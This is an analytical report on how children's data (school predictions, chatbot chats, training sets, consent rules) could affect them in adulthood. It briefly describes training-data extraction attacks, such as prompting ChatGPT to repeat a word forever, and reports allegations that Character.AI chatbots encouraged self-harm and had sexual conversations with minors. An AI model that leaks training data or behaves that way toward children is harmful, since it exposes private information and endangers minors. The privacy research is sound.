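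The case ended in December 2024, shortly before trial. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), an account from the organisation that brought the suit, reports that the sheriff admitted the home checks had violated the First, Fourth and Fourteenth Amendments. He agreed to a six-figure payment and promised never to resume the programme, which he had already begun to phase out.

The settlement did not decide whether the sheriff could lawfully search school and child-welfare records for future criminals. There is no public evidence that the school list affected any pupil as an adult, though outsiders would have struggled to find any while the names were secret. The sheriff's office refused to give a civil rights group even de-identified data. Southern Legal Counsel, which led the group's case, reports that a Florida appeals court ruled the refusal unlawful.

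### Wisconsin's dropout scores

Wisconsin used similar school data for a better purpose. From 2012, its Dropout Early Warning System gave middle-school pupils a score from 0 to 100 for their likelihood of finishing high school on time. The score drew on more than 40 pieces of information, including the pupil's test results, race and family income, and the size of the school. School counsellors mainly used the scores to decide which pupils to look at first as they entered ninth grade.

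*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton et al., 2023) evaluated the system with data on more than 200,000 students. The system was good at sorting students into groups, but 70 percent of those it labelled high-risk still graduated on time, compared with nearly 97 percent of those it labelled low-risk.

To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers compared pupils just above and just below the cut-offs between risk categories. These pupils have almost the same scores, but their schools see different labels, so a difference in graduation rates is probably due to the label and what the school did about it. Being placed in the higher-risk category appeared to raise the chance of graduating on time by 5 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −2 to 12 percent, so the labels may have had no effect. The interval also makes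 it unlikely that the labels did much harm to graduation among pupils near the cut-offs, which is some evidence against the fear that a higher-risk label makes pupils less likely to graduate.

It is hard to know why the effect was so small. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no firm instructions on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what the schools did.

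Perdomo and colleagues also found that facts about a pupil's school and district predicted dropping out almost as well as the full system did. Five schools accounted for 10 percent of Wisconsin's dropouts. The state could have sent more help to schools like these without scoring any child. The researchers caution that this may not hold in places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

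Some former pupils disliked Wisconsin's dropout risk scores regardless of their effect. Kennise Perry, then 21, who thought her schools had probably considered her high-risk, told The Markup, "you're already labeling them" (*Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, 2023). The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on October 12, 2023, to explore tools that better met schools' needs. It had published them on a platform for school staff, so employers had no ordinary way to see them.

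### Identity fraud against children

A thief who opens a credit account in a six-year-old's name may go unnoticed for twelve years, because most people first check their credit when they want to borrow. Javelin Strategy & Research (2021), a market-research firm, estimated that identity theft and fraud had affected more than 1.25 million US children in the past year, costing each family over $1,100 on average. More than half of the cases involved children aged nine or younger. Goldberg (2022), in *Child Identity Fraud*, gave the firm's estimate for the year to July 2022 as 915,000 children, or roughly one US child in 80. Such estimates cannot include frauds that families have not yet discovered.

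Probably very little of this fraud began with data from an AI company, though these figures don't measure that share. Javelin found that over 70 percent of the victims knew the perpetrator, and a relative already has the child's birthdate and may have the Social Security card. A chatbot seldom learns a child's Social Security number, but leaked toy or chatbot records, such as Bondu's, could supply the other personal details a thief needs. US parents can freeze a young child's credit file for free, which blocks most new accounts regardless of where the data leaked from.

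### Work, credit and insurance

No adult is known to have been refused work, credit or insurance because of what they told a chatbot as a child. This is only mildly reassuring, because the first teenagers to use ChatGPT are just reaching adulthood and rejected applicants often never learn the real reason.

The closest thing to a case is an unverified Reddit post, discussed in the Ohio Employer Law Blog's *Your ChatGPT history as a hiring test* (2026). The poster claimed that an interviewer had asked them to open ChatGPT and have it analyse their "behavioral tendencies" from past conversations. The blog points out that US disability law restricts medical questions before a job offer, and a chatbot's answer might well reveal an illness. If a 22-year-old has used the same account since she was 14, the answer could also draw on what she said as a child.

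Criminal courts already see adults' chats with AI systems. In *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, Waldvogel and De Vynck report that OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to authorities in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. But in criminal cases, police often get chats because the owner lets them look. An employer or insurer could also get old chats by asking the applicant for them, without any leak or sale.

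### Legal limits on old information

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects. Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company can still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The conditions are stricter for health data.

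Recital 71 adds that such decisions "should not concern a child". The UK regulator, the ICO, explains in *What if we want to profile children or make automated decisions* that this is not an absolute ban, because the articles do not repeat it. Even an absolute ban would do little for Theo, because a lender that scores him at thirty is making a decision about an adult, though all the data may come from his childhood.

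Article 22 of the GDPR would protect Theo at thirty, and it covers inferences because it expressly includes profiling. But it applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't cover a decision that a manager really makes after reading his profile. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score is an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22, but a later draft by member states dropped that change, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by the campaign group EDRi.

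Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some uses of AI outright, including scoring people over time on their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. The ban applies if the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. It would probably apply if a landlord rejected an adult applicant because of a "reliability" score built from years of the applicant's teenage chats. The age of the chats would strengthen the applicant's case, because it makes their link to the tenancy even weaker.

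Another ban covers AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. A European police force with an algorithm as crude as Pasco County's might escape this ban, because the act does not count software that only follows rules written by people as AI. The sheriff's opponents called his algorithm "a glorified Excel spreadsheet". The act also bans AI that infers emotions at work and in schools, with medical and safety exceptions, but only from biometric data such as a voice, so typed chats are not covered.

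Most AI used for hiring or credit scoring is legal under the EU AI Act but counts as high-risk, so it is subject to requirements such as human oversight. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports a May 2026 deal on a new timetable for these rules.

In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires agencies that compile reports on people for lenders, insurers and employers to leave out most adverse items more than seven years old, though criminal convictions can stay. Under this limit, an item from age eleven would drop out at eighteen, and one from age seventeen at twenty-four. But the limit does not apply to reports for jobs paying $75,000 or more, or for loans or life insurance of $150,000 or more. Congress set those amounts in 1996, when they were worth about twice as much, so inflation has steadily removed people from the rule's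 protection.

It is unclear whether the seven-year limit covers inferences, because the statute does not address new conclusions drawn from old facts. Suppose Nora applies for a $60,000 job at twenty-four, and a screening firm has a chat she wrote at fourteen about skipping lunch. The firm could not report the chat as an adverse item, because it is ten years old. If the firm instead ran the chat through a model and reported a "low resilience" score, it could argue that the score was new. The sensible reading would date the score by the facts behind it, since otherwise any agency could avoid the limit by turning an old item into a score.

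The act also applies only if the score is a "consumer report". A chatbot company that uses its own records to choose its own staff is not supplying one. A pending case will test whether the act covers firms that score applicants for other companies. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), applicants are suing Eightfold AI, whose software predicts whether people will suit a job and labels them with terms such as "team player" or "introvert". They say it compiled their data without the disclosures and consent the act requires. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) argues that the more a tool infers or scores, the stronger the case for treating its output as a consumer report. If the court agrees, Nora would have a right to dispute a "low resilience" label from a scoring firm, but not one in a company's private files.

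US states also let people seal many juvenile records, which hides them from most employers and landlords. The rules vary by state and usually cover the files of courts, police and other public agencies. They do not cover a chat company's copy of the same events, or anything inferred from it. Sealing may therefore be available to a boy who was caught shoplifting but not to one who only told a chatbot that he had done it.

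### Adults who want their records

Some adults would be glad to have their childhood records. British people who grew up in foster care often ask councils for their files to find out why they were taken from their parents. An adult seeking an ADHD diagnosis normally needs evidence of symptoms before the age of twelve, and may have only a parent's memory or a few school reports. Years of the person's own childhood messages could be much better evidence. They could also support someone who reports at thirty that a relative abused them at nine. A rule that deleted all childhood data when a person turned eighteen would destroy these records, sometimes before the person realised they needed them.

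Schools can also benefit from early data. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites a trial as evidence that early warning systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure. Perdomo and colleagues describe the same trial of 73 schools less favourably, reporting a small reduction in chronic absence and no effect on suspensions or low grade averages. Even a better result would be a weak reason to keep the data until a pupil is thirty, because a school needs only the current year's data to spot a pupil who has stopped attending.

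### Whether people will learn to discount childhood

A common reply to these worries is that everyone will soon have an embarrassing childhood record, so nobody will care. Employers could not reject everyone who had ever said something foolish at fourteen, because they would have nobody left to hire. Attitudes do change in this way. In 1992 Bill Clinton felt he had to say that he had tried marijuana but had not inhaled. In 2006 Barack Obama said that he had inhaled frequently as a kid, and two years later he won the presidency.

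People don't always make allowances for how young someone was when they wrote something. In March 2021 Alexi McCammond, then 27, gave up the editorship of *Teen Vogue* before starting the job, after staff objected to offensive tweets about Asian people that she had written at 17. Everybody involved knew how old she had been when she wrote them, and she had apologised two years earlier. The tweets were public, and readers may be more forgiving of something a child typed in private.

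People are also more likely to discount embarrassing information than information they think is useful. An insurer might believe that Theo's eating disorder raised his risk without being shocked by it. An employer with 200 applicants for one post can choose between two good candidates on a slight preference for the cleaner file, without condemning either. Some children will leave more damaging records than others. A child who told a chatbot about violence at home leaves much more for a stranger to misjudge than one who had a calm home and somebody to talk to, and who may have asked only about homework.

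A reader can make allowances for a remark written at fourteen only if she knows the writer's age, and a score based on the remark may not show it. Researchers could test how much this matters by giving recruiters applications that differ only in how they present one discreditable remark. Some recruiters would see the remark dated to age fifteen, some would see it dated to age twenty-five, and some would see only a low "judgement" score derived from it. If the score hurt applicants as much as the remark dated to twenty-five, applicants judged by such scores would not benefit from recruiters' tolerance of teenagers.

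## Training models on children's data

A company that trains a model on a child's chats may benefit from them long after deleting the transcripts. Whether the training can also harm the child in adulthood depends largely on whether anyone can extract the child's words from the model.

Suppose a chatbot company copies Nora's sentence about her mother's chemo into a file of training text. The file now holds another copy of an ordinary childhood record. Training on the sentence also changes the model's weights very slightly. In rare cases, the sentence becomes extractable, meaning someone who types a suitable opening can get the model to produce the rest.

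Almost everything in a training file influences the model's weights, but only a small part of it can be extracted from the model. When a company says its model "does not store" children's chats, it may mean only that nobody can easily extract them. A critic may say a model "contains" a child's secrets after showing only that they were in the training file.

### Why a model memorises some text

A model can predict most of what Nora types without memorising any of it. After "I didn't finish my", it can give "homework" a high probability because millions of other people have written similar sentences. But knowing English wouldn't help it predict that the code for her bicycle lock is 4471. It can only reduce its error on those digits by storing them. It rarely does so after a single appearance, because each training step changes the weights so little. If the same digits keep recurring after the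 same words, each step moves the weights in the same direction, and the changes add up.

The text at greatest risk is therefore both unpredictable and repeated, such as a phone number at the bottom of hundreds of emails. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work showing that extractable memorisation rises consistently with both model size and the number of repeats. Nora typed her unusual sentence about the chemo only once, but her surname and the name of her school might appear in hundreds of her chats.

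### Measuring memorisation with planted secrets

To measure memorisation, researchers plant invented secrets, which they call canaries, in the training data and then test whether the model has picked them up. They often report a canary's exposure, which compares the real secret with all the other values it could have had:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the real secret)

Suppose the secret is one of 16 possible codes. The researchers calculate the probability the trained model gives each code and rank the codes from most to least likely. If the real code ranks second, its exposure is log₂ 16 − log₂ 2 = 4 − 1 = 3. If it ranks first, its exposure is 4, the maximum for 16 codes. If it ranks eighth, its exposure is only 1, about what one would expect from a model that had learned nothing about it. Exposure rises by one point each time the real code's rank number halves.

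In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, OpenAI researchers Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In one experiment, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on 10,003 examples of customers' questions to a bank. They added an invented customer name and a four-digit reference code to some of the examples, then hid the code and tested whether the model could recall it. There were 10,000 possible codes, so the maximum exposure was 13.29.

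| How the code appeared in training | Median exposure (maximum 13.29) |
|---|---|
| 64 times, in both the customer's message and the reply | Below 1.2 |
| 16 times, only in the reply | 13.29 |
| 4 times, only in the reply; every planted code had 4 repeats | 3.36 |
| 4 times, only in the reply; other codes had different numbers of repeats | 13.29 |
| 8 times, only in the reply, early in training | 3.68 |
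| 8 times, only in the reply, late in training | 13.29 |
| 8 times, only in the reply, late in training, with shrinking steps | 1.32 |

The gap between the top two rows is the most important result for children's chats. In this kind of fine-tuning, the model learns to predict only the reply, using the user's message as context. When the customer's message included the code, the model learned to copy it from there and could recall almost nothing once the researchers hid it. When the code appeared only in the reply, the model had to memorize it.

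A chatbot's reply often repeats what the child has just said. If a company fine-tunes a model on a chat in which Nora mentions the chemo and the chatbot answers, "I'm sorry your mum is back in hospital", the model probably learns how to respond to the message it is given, but very little about Nora. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) goes further, claiming that chatbots built for specific tasks do not memorise the user's input at all. This may not hold in general, because Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that the input still affects how the weights change.

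The same result suggests that a well-meaning company could make exposure worse by anonymising only one side of a chat. If its software removed Nora's surname from her messages but missed it in the chatbot's replies, the company would recreate the condition with the highest exposure. The researchers did not test real anonymising software, but a company that anonymises its chats should anonymise both sides of the conversation.

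A company could also train on whole conversations as plain text, and then the model has to predict Nora's words as well as the chatbot's. The reassuring result in the top row would not apply to that kind of training.

The risk to any one child is hard to state, as the other rows show. The median exposure for codes repeated four times went from 3.36 to the maximum when the researchers changed how often the other planted codes appeared. So how well a model memorises Nora's details may depend on what other children typed. Timing also mattered, but its effect reversed when the training steps shrank over time, as they do in many real training runs. High exposure does not guarantee that the model will write the secret out, so the researchers measured that separately.

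### What people can extract from finished models

The early extraction studies mostly established that training text could be recovered from a language model. In 2021, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini recovered hundreds of passages of training text from GPT-2, including one person's name, phone number and email address. Two years later, some of the same researchers got ChatGPT to produce training text by asking it to repeat a single word forever.

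*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives a more recent measurement, though on GPT-J-6B, a model from 2021. The researchers gave the model a blank email header 5,000 times. On average, the replies contained 374 different email addresses from the Enron emails, a collection of the failed energy company's messages that was part of the model's training data. The researchers counted only addresses they could find in that data, because a model continuing "please send an email to" will almost always produce something that looks like an address, whether or not the address exists. The same caution applies to a child's secrets, since a model might complete a sentence about Nora's mother with an illness that is plausible but wrong.

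Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, deal with this problem by comparing training text with similar text that the model cannot have seen. They gave the model OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and checked whether it continued them word for word. They did the same with 5,000 passages from entries dated after its training ended.

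The model reproduced 10-token continuations for 7.54 percent of the training passages. The expected rate for passages outside its training data was 1.84 percent, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be correct predictions of text it had not memorised. For 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74 percent and 0.04 percent. A long exact match is therefore much rarer than a short one, but much stronger evidence of memorisation.

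Cooper and colleagues then tested whether Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised whole books, comparing each with a newer book by the same author. They counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage in the newer book, after removing quotations from older works. By this test the model had memorised 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* but practically none of *Killer Instinct*, another book it had trained on.

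Even a memorised passage may be impossible to extract in practice. If the model produces a passage with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A passage with a one in 100,000 chance of being generated on each attempt has about a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 attempts, and a 95 percent chance in 300,000. But the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* was so low that some passages counted as memorised at a probability of about 10⁻²¹. Generating a given passage at that probability with 95 percent confidence would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. Only 12.3 percent of the book could be extracted word for word within 100,000 attempts, or 18.7 percent if small differences were allowed.

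These results are for a bestseller that people have copied and quoted all over the internet. Wikipedia passages are a closer comparison for a child's chat, but other websites copy Wikipedia too. A sentence that a child typed once should be harder to extract than text from the bestseller or Wikipedia, unless the company trained on it repeatedly. A company could test this by planting invented children's chats in its training data, trying to extract them from the model, and publishing how many it recovered.

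### Which companies train on minors' chats

The best survey of company practice is the Stanford study by King and colleagues, which covers 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The researchers started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to more specific policies. They also opened a new account with each chatbot to find documents not included in the main policy. Team members labelled the relevant provisions by hand, using categories based mainly on California's privacy law, and a colleague checked each person's work.

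This method shows what companies tell their users, which may differ from what they do, so the finding that four of the six appear to train on children's chats is less certain than it sounds. Google said it would train on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. Amazon's privacy policy did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot. Amazon accepts users from age 13 according to the paper's text, but not according to one of its tables. The evidence is clearest for OpenAI and Meta, but even there the researchers relied on what the companies did not say.

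The table combines their findings with a few later announcements by the companies.

| Company | Minors' accounts | Training on minors' chats |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | From 13 | On by default; the teenager can switch it off, as can a parent with a linked account |
| Meta | From 13 | No exception for minors in the policies studied |
| Google | From 13; younger with a parent's permission | Teenagers must opt in; Google says it does not train on under-13s' Gemini chats |
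| Microsoft | Yes | Excludes signed-in users under 18 |
| Amazon | Unclear | The chatbot's notice allows training and does not mention minors |
| Anthropic | Adults only | A child who gives a false age gets the adult default, which is on |

Microsoft's and Google's rules show that a large company can run a chatbot for teenagers without training on their chats by default. But both rules work only if the company knows the user's age. Microsoft's exclusion also covers only signed-in users, so if a fifteen-year-old uses Copilot without signing in, those chats may be used for training.

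AI companies usually give business customers' data more default protection from training than they give teenagers' data. OpenAI, for example, does not train on organisations' data unless they opt in. King and colleagues recommend that companies never opt children into training by default.

Some companies also try to limit the personal data a model could reveal. Microsoft was the only one of the six whose policies described removing details such as names, phone numbers and addresses from chats before training. Anthropic says it trains its models not to repeat personal data. That makes ordinary users less likely to obtain it, but researchers have repeatedly got around similar safeguards.

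### Children's photos in LAION-5B

Children's data also gets into models without the children ever using AI. The German nonprofit LAION assembled LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption, for training image models. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained it on parts of the collection. In June 2024 Human Rights Watch reported finding 170 photos of Brazilian children in LAION-5B, and the next month 190 of Australian children. It had looked at less than 0.0001 percent of the collection.

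Some captions or web addresses included children's names, and one Australian caption included the full names and ages of two small boys and the name of their preschool. Families had posted many of the photos on personal blogs years earlier, for a few relatives and friends. One image came from a YouTube video that its owner had set to "unlisted" to keep it out of search results.

LAION confirmed that the collection included these photos and promised to remove them. It disputed that models trained on the collection could reproduce personal data exactly, and said that children and their guardians were responsible for taking personal photos off the internet. Preschoolers could not reasonably be expected to do this, and removing the photos from the web would not have helped much, because it does not affect models that have already trained on them.

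LAION took its entire LAION-5B dataset offline in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found that it included links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. In August 2024 it released a new version, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 such links removed. People who downloaded the old version may still have copies.

Because this collection is public, anyone can download the caption and read the two boys' names without having to extract them from a model. The photos may also help image models produce convincing pictures of children in general, including abusive ones, although no single photo makes much difference.

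A rule that excludes minors' accounts would miss photos of children on adults' accounts. In September 2024 a Meta executive told an Australian Senate inquiry that the company did not train on the accounts of under-18s but did use public photos of children that adults had posted.

### Kentucky's case against Character.AI

In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character.AI and its two founders. Most of the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is about chatbots that allegedly encouraged self-harm or had sexual conversations with minors, but three of its five counts centre on children's data. The state alleges that the company failed to keep out children under 13 and designed chatbots that imitated friendship. It says that children then disclosed their names, ages, preferences, and emotional and health-related information, which the company used to train its language model and earn subscription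 revenue.

Kentucky also accuses Character.AI of fine-tuning its model on data it had already collected, without users' consent, and of concealing this. The state wants a court order against these practices, repayment of the profits, and up to $2,000 for each wilful violation. According to The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*, the company said it was reviewing the allegations and had invested heavily in safety features for minors.

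These are allegations, and in the redacted version that the state filed in January, the paragraphs about training give no figures and cite no internal documents. But Character.AI states in its own documentation that it trains on users' interactions, so the hardest points for the state to prove may be what the company told users and how much of the data came from children. Kentucky does not need to show that anyone can extract a child's chat from the model, because it argues that taking the data was itself unfair.

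### Consent to training under COPPA

The revised COPPA rule requires a company to let parents agree to it collecting and using their child's data without also agreeing to it disclosing the data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC (2025) explained in its commentary on the rule that disclosing children's data to third parties to train or develop AI is not integral, so it needs separate parental consent.

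Suppose a toy company sends a child's question to an outside AI developer, whose model writes the answer. That disclosure is probably integral to the service, because the toy couldn't talk without it. If the developer also keeps the question to train its next model, the parent must be able to refuse that use and still use the toy.

The commentary leaves open what happens when a company trains its own model. The requirement for separate consent doesn't seem to apply, since no data goes to a third party. The company still has to tell parents how it will use the data and get their general consent, but a parent who objects to the training may have to give up the whole service. This favours large companies that build their own models over small ones that use someone else's, even though training on a child's data affects the model's weights in the same way in both cases.

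Other parts of the rule still limit a company's own training. The company can't keep the data indefinitely, even to improve its products, as the government argued in the Alexa case. But it could train on a child's chats within a month and then delete them, which could satisfy a strict retention limit while still letting the company benefit from the chats through its model. The FTC could close this gap by treating training as a separate use that parents can refuse, whoever does the training.

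COPPA doesn't cover teenagers, but New York's Child Data Protection Act probably requires informed consent to train models on their chats, because training a future model isn't strictly necessary to answer a seventeen-year-old's question.

### Whether a model contains personal data

European regulators and courts have to decide whether the GDPR applies to the model itself. If a model contains personal data, the company needs a legal basis for using it, and people may have rights over the data it contains. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model stores no personal data, because its weights hold only fragments of language and the relations between them.

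The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, wrote in Opinion 28/2024, published in December 2024, that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that regulators must assess each case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that a user could get such data from the model's answers, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

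This approach fits the research well. A passage that comes out within a few thousand attempts can be extracted by reasonable means, while one that would take 3 × 10²¹ attempts surely cannot, even though the model has memorised it in a statistical sense. The board did not give a number for "insignificant", so companies and regulators can still argue about the cases in between. A model that looks anonymous today could also fail the test later if somebody finds a better method of extraction.

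Under the opinion, a company may also be able to rely on legitimate interest to develop a model if it needs the personal data for that purpose and passes the GDPR's balancing test, which calls for particular care with children. But the board accepted that the GDPR does not apply to later use of a model if the company trained it unlawfully and then made it truly anonymous. A regulator could still penalise the original training, but the company might be able to keep using what it had gained from the children's chats.

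In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, to amend the GDPR to state explicitly that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. People would have an unconditional right to object, and companies would still have to weigh their own interests against those of the people whose data they use, particularly children. The change would make it harder to argue that AI training always needs consent, but it would not give companies free use of children's chats. Member states have been redrafting the bill that contains the GDPR changes, which is separate from the deal on the AI Act that the EU reached in May 2026.

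### How much one child's data matters

Suppose Nora writes 200 words a day to a chatbot from age nine to seventeen. That is about 584,000 words, or roughly 780,000 tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens. If all Nora's chats went into a training set of that size, they would make up about one part in 19 million, and her sentence about the chemo would be less than one part in 500 billion.

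The share would be much larger in a smaller training set. If a toy company fine-tuned a model on a billion tokens, the same chats would be about one part in 1,300, and a model fine-tuned for Nora alone would have no dilution. Dilution also gives weaker protection to text that repeats or that the model has to recall without help from the context, as the planted codes showed. King and colleagues note that isolating the effect of any one piece of training data is practically impossible, which makes the risk to a particular child hard to estimate. That uncertainty is a reason for some caution about small models built on children's conversations.

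A large general-purpose model probably poses very little danger to Nora as an adult. Someone who wanted to learn about her childhood from the model would have to guess how her messages began, try many times, and then work out which answers were true. Stealing or buying the chat logs, which have her name on them, would be far easier. The greater harm from training is indirect, because it gives the company a reason to keep those logs, as with Anthropic's five-year training copies.

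Training on children's chats also has benefits. A chatbot trained on them might recognise that a nine-year-old who says her uncle's "game" makes her tummy hurt may be describing abuse. Developers could get some similar data from families who agree to take part, or from child psychologists who write realistic examples, but neither would cover everything children say.

The same training could make a companion app better at keeping lonely fifteen-year-olds talking after midnight. This would harm the next group of fifteen-year-olds even if the model retained nothing about the children whose chats it was trained on.

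When people fear that a chatbot will recite a child's secrets, companies can fairly respond that one child's chats are a tiny share of the training data. But that also undermines the case for using her chats against her wishes or her parents'. If Nora's 584,000 words make no measurable difference to the model, the company loses nothing by leaving them out.

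## Consent given by a child or a parent, and whether it binds the adult

When Nora was nine, her father ticked a box that let a homework chatbot store and use what she typed. If the company still has her chats when she is thirty, it will probably cite his consent as its justification. Whether that justification holds depends on what her father could agree to on her behalf, and for how long.

### What valid consent needs

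In Europe, consent is valid only if it meets four conditions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Consent under GDPR* (2026), people must have a real choice, agree to each purpose specifically, know who will use the data and why, and show their agreement through a clear action. They must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. For children, it helps to consider understanding separately, because a child can receive clear information and still not grasp it.

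Nobody could have fully informed Nora's father, because the company did not know what it would be able to do with her chats in twenty years. A parent who bought a CloudPets toy in 2016 could learn that it stored voice messages, but not that by 2023 software would be able to imitate a voice from three seconds of audio. The longer a company keeps the data, the more outdated the information behind the parent's consent becomes. The board also considers a purpose like "improving user experience" too vague for valid consent, and "developing new services" seems no more specific.

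Teenagers may understand more than the law assumes. *Adolescent Assent and Reconsent for Biobanking* (Kasperbauer and Halverson, 2021) describes a study that tested how well people aged 12 to 24 could understand and reason about giving samples to a biobank, which stores human tissue and data for research. After adjusting for health literacy and affluence, the study found no significant difference in overall capacity across those ages. But it tested people on information prepared by researchers, and few chatbots explain a choice so carefully at sign-up. Adults and adolescents also commonly fail to realise that biobanks store samples indefinitely, which is the most important point for a childhood record.

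A six-year-old can't understand what happens to her data, so a parent has to decide. Parents understand more than the child, but they often know little about what a company does with the data, as Addae, Rogachova and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children*. They also can't predict what the child will say. Nora's father, for example, agreed to a homework helper before she typed anything about her mother's chemo.

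Consent also means little if people lose too much by refusing. The board gives the example of a photo-editing app that asks for a user's location and for permission to show targeted advertising. The app needs neither to edit photos, so it must still work for people who refuse. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company that relies on consent for training shouldn't stop helping a child with fractions because her father refuses. Families have less freedom in practice than this suggests. A pupil whose teacher sets work on a chatbot can hardly decline, and neither can a father whose daughter has just unwrapped a talking toy in front of her friends.

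For the later adult, the clearest problem with a parent's consent is withdrawing it. COPPA lets a parent stop further collection and have the data deleted, but a child under 13 can't do this herself and may not know that there is consent to withdraw. Under the GDPR, withdrawal stops a company from using the data from then on but doesn't make its earlier use unlawful. If the company trained a model on Nora's chats while the consent was in force, her later withdrawal doesn't change the model.

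### How companies verify a parent's consent

The FTC's *A Guide for Business and Parents and Small Entity Compliance Guide* lists ways a company can check that the person consenting is a parent. The parent can return a signed form, pay with a card, speak to trained staff by phone or video, or show official identification. These identity checks are imperfect. A company that uses a card payment properly has met its obligation even if it can't tell whether the cardholder is the child's parent or another adult.

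A company that will use the data only internally can choose an easier method called "email plus". The parent agrees by replying to an email, and the company confirms this with a later message, call or letter. Training the company's own model is an internal use because no data goes to a third party. Two emails could therefore be enough to authorise the training, even though the model may last long after the parent loses interest in the app.

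Citron and Waldman (2025), in *Rethinking Youth Privacy*, argue that parental consent mostly benefits companies, which can collect what they like once a parent consents. They think no parent can meaningfully limit this collection, and would make the companies responsible instead. They also point out that some parents are a danger to their children. Adults have beaten children or thrown them out of their homes after reading their private online activity and learning that they were gay or transgender. A parent's right to review a child's data can expose what the child wanted to keep from that parent.

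This is a strong argument against making a parent's consent the child's main protection, but a weak one against asking parents at all. If the law forbade companies to keep children's chats for years, parents would still have useful choices to make, such as whether a six-year-old should have a talking toy. Parental consent becomes a problem when the law lets a parent's signature authorise things that few parents would have chosen if asked about them separately.

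### What happens at 13, 16 and 18

| Law | Who consents | What happens when the child reaches the age |
|---|---|---|
| COPPA (US) | A parent, for a child under 13 | The company no longer needs a parent's consent for new data; the act has no procedure for asking the child about the old consent |
| GDPR, where the company relies on consent | A parent, for a child under 16, or under a lower national age of at least 13 | The parent's consent continues, but the child can confirm, change or withdraw it |
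| GDPR, where the company relies on legitimate interest | Nobody | There is no consent to withdraw, but the person can object |
| PIPEDA (Canada) | The child, if mature enough to understand; otherwise a parent | There is no fixed age |

Congress set COPPA's age cutoff at 13 because it thought younger children were especially vulnerable to marketers and might not understand the risks of giving out personal information. A company's duties over data it collected before a child turned 13 continue after that birthday, because the limit on retention applies to information collected from a child. The FTC's guide tells companies to get a parent's consent again if they materially change their practices. But if a company wants to use a ten-year-old's chats for something new when she is fifteen, it is unclear whether it needs consent from her parent, from her, or from nobody.

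European countries have set different ages at which children can consent for themselves, such as 16 in Germany and 15 in France. When a child reaches that age, regulators expect the company to tell her that she can now withdraw her parent's consent. If she does nothing, the consent remains valid. CIPL's *GDPR Implementation in Respect of Children's Data and Consent* (2018), a paper from a privacy think tank with corporate members, also recommended that a parent's consent stay valid after this age. There is a good practical reason for this. If the consent expired on a girl's sixteenth birthday, she could lose her account and the exam notes stored in it.

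The rule works only if the notice reaches her. Her mother may have set up the account in 2020 with an email address that the girl has never used. The girl's silence would then count as agreement, although she never saw the notice. If she withdraws consent, the company can't simply switch to claiming a legitimate interest in the same processing, because it must choose its legal basis before it collects the data.

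Turning 18 has no effect under COPPA or the GDPR's rules on consent, so neither requires a company to ask a new adult whether it may keep the data it holds from her childhood.

Canada looks at each child's maturity instead of setting a fixed age for consent. This fits how children develop, but Addae and colleagues note that it makes it hard for developers to know whose consent they need. A chatbot company with millions of young users can't interview them all, and a fixed age at least gives it a clear rule.

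### Whether a parent's consent lasts into adulthood

The case against holding Nora to her father's tick has four premises:

1. The long-term consequences of keeping and using a childhood record fall on the later adult.
2. That adult could not consent when the company collected the data.
3. A parent may consent for a child only within the child's interests.
4. Indefinite retention and training go beyond those interests.

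If all four are true, the father's consent either lapses when Nora grows up or never covered these uses.

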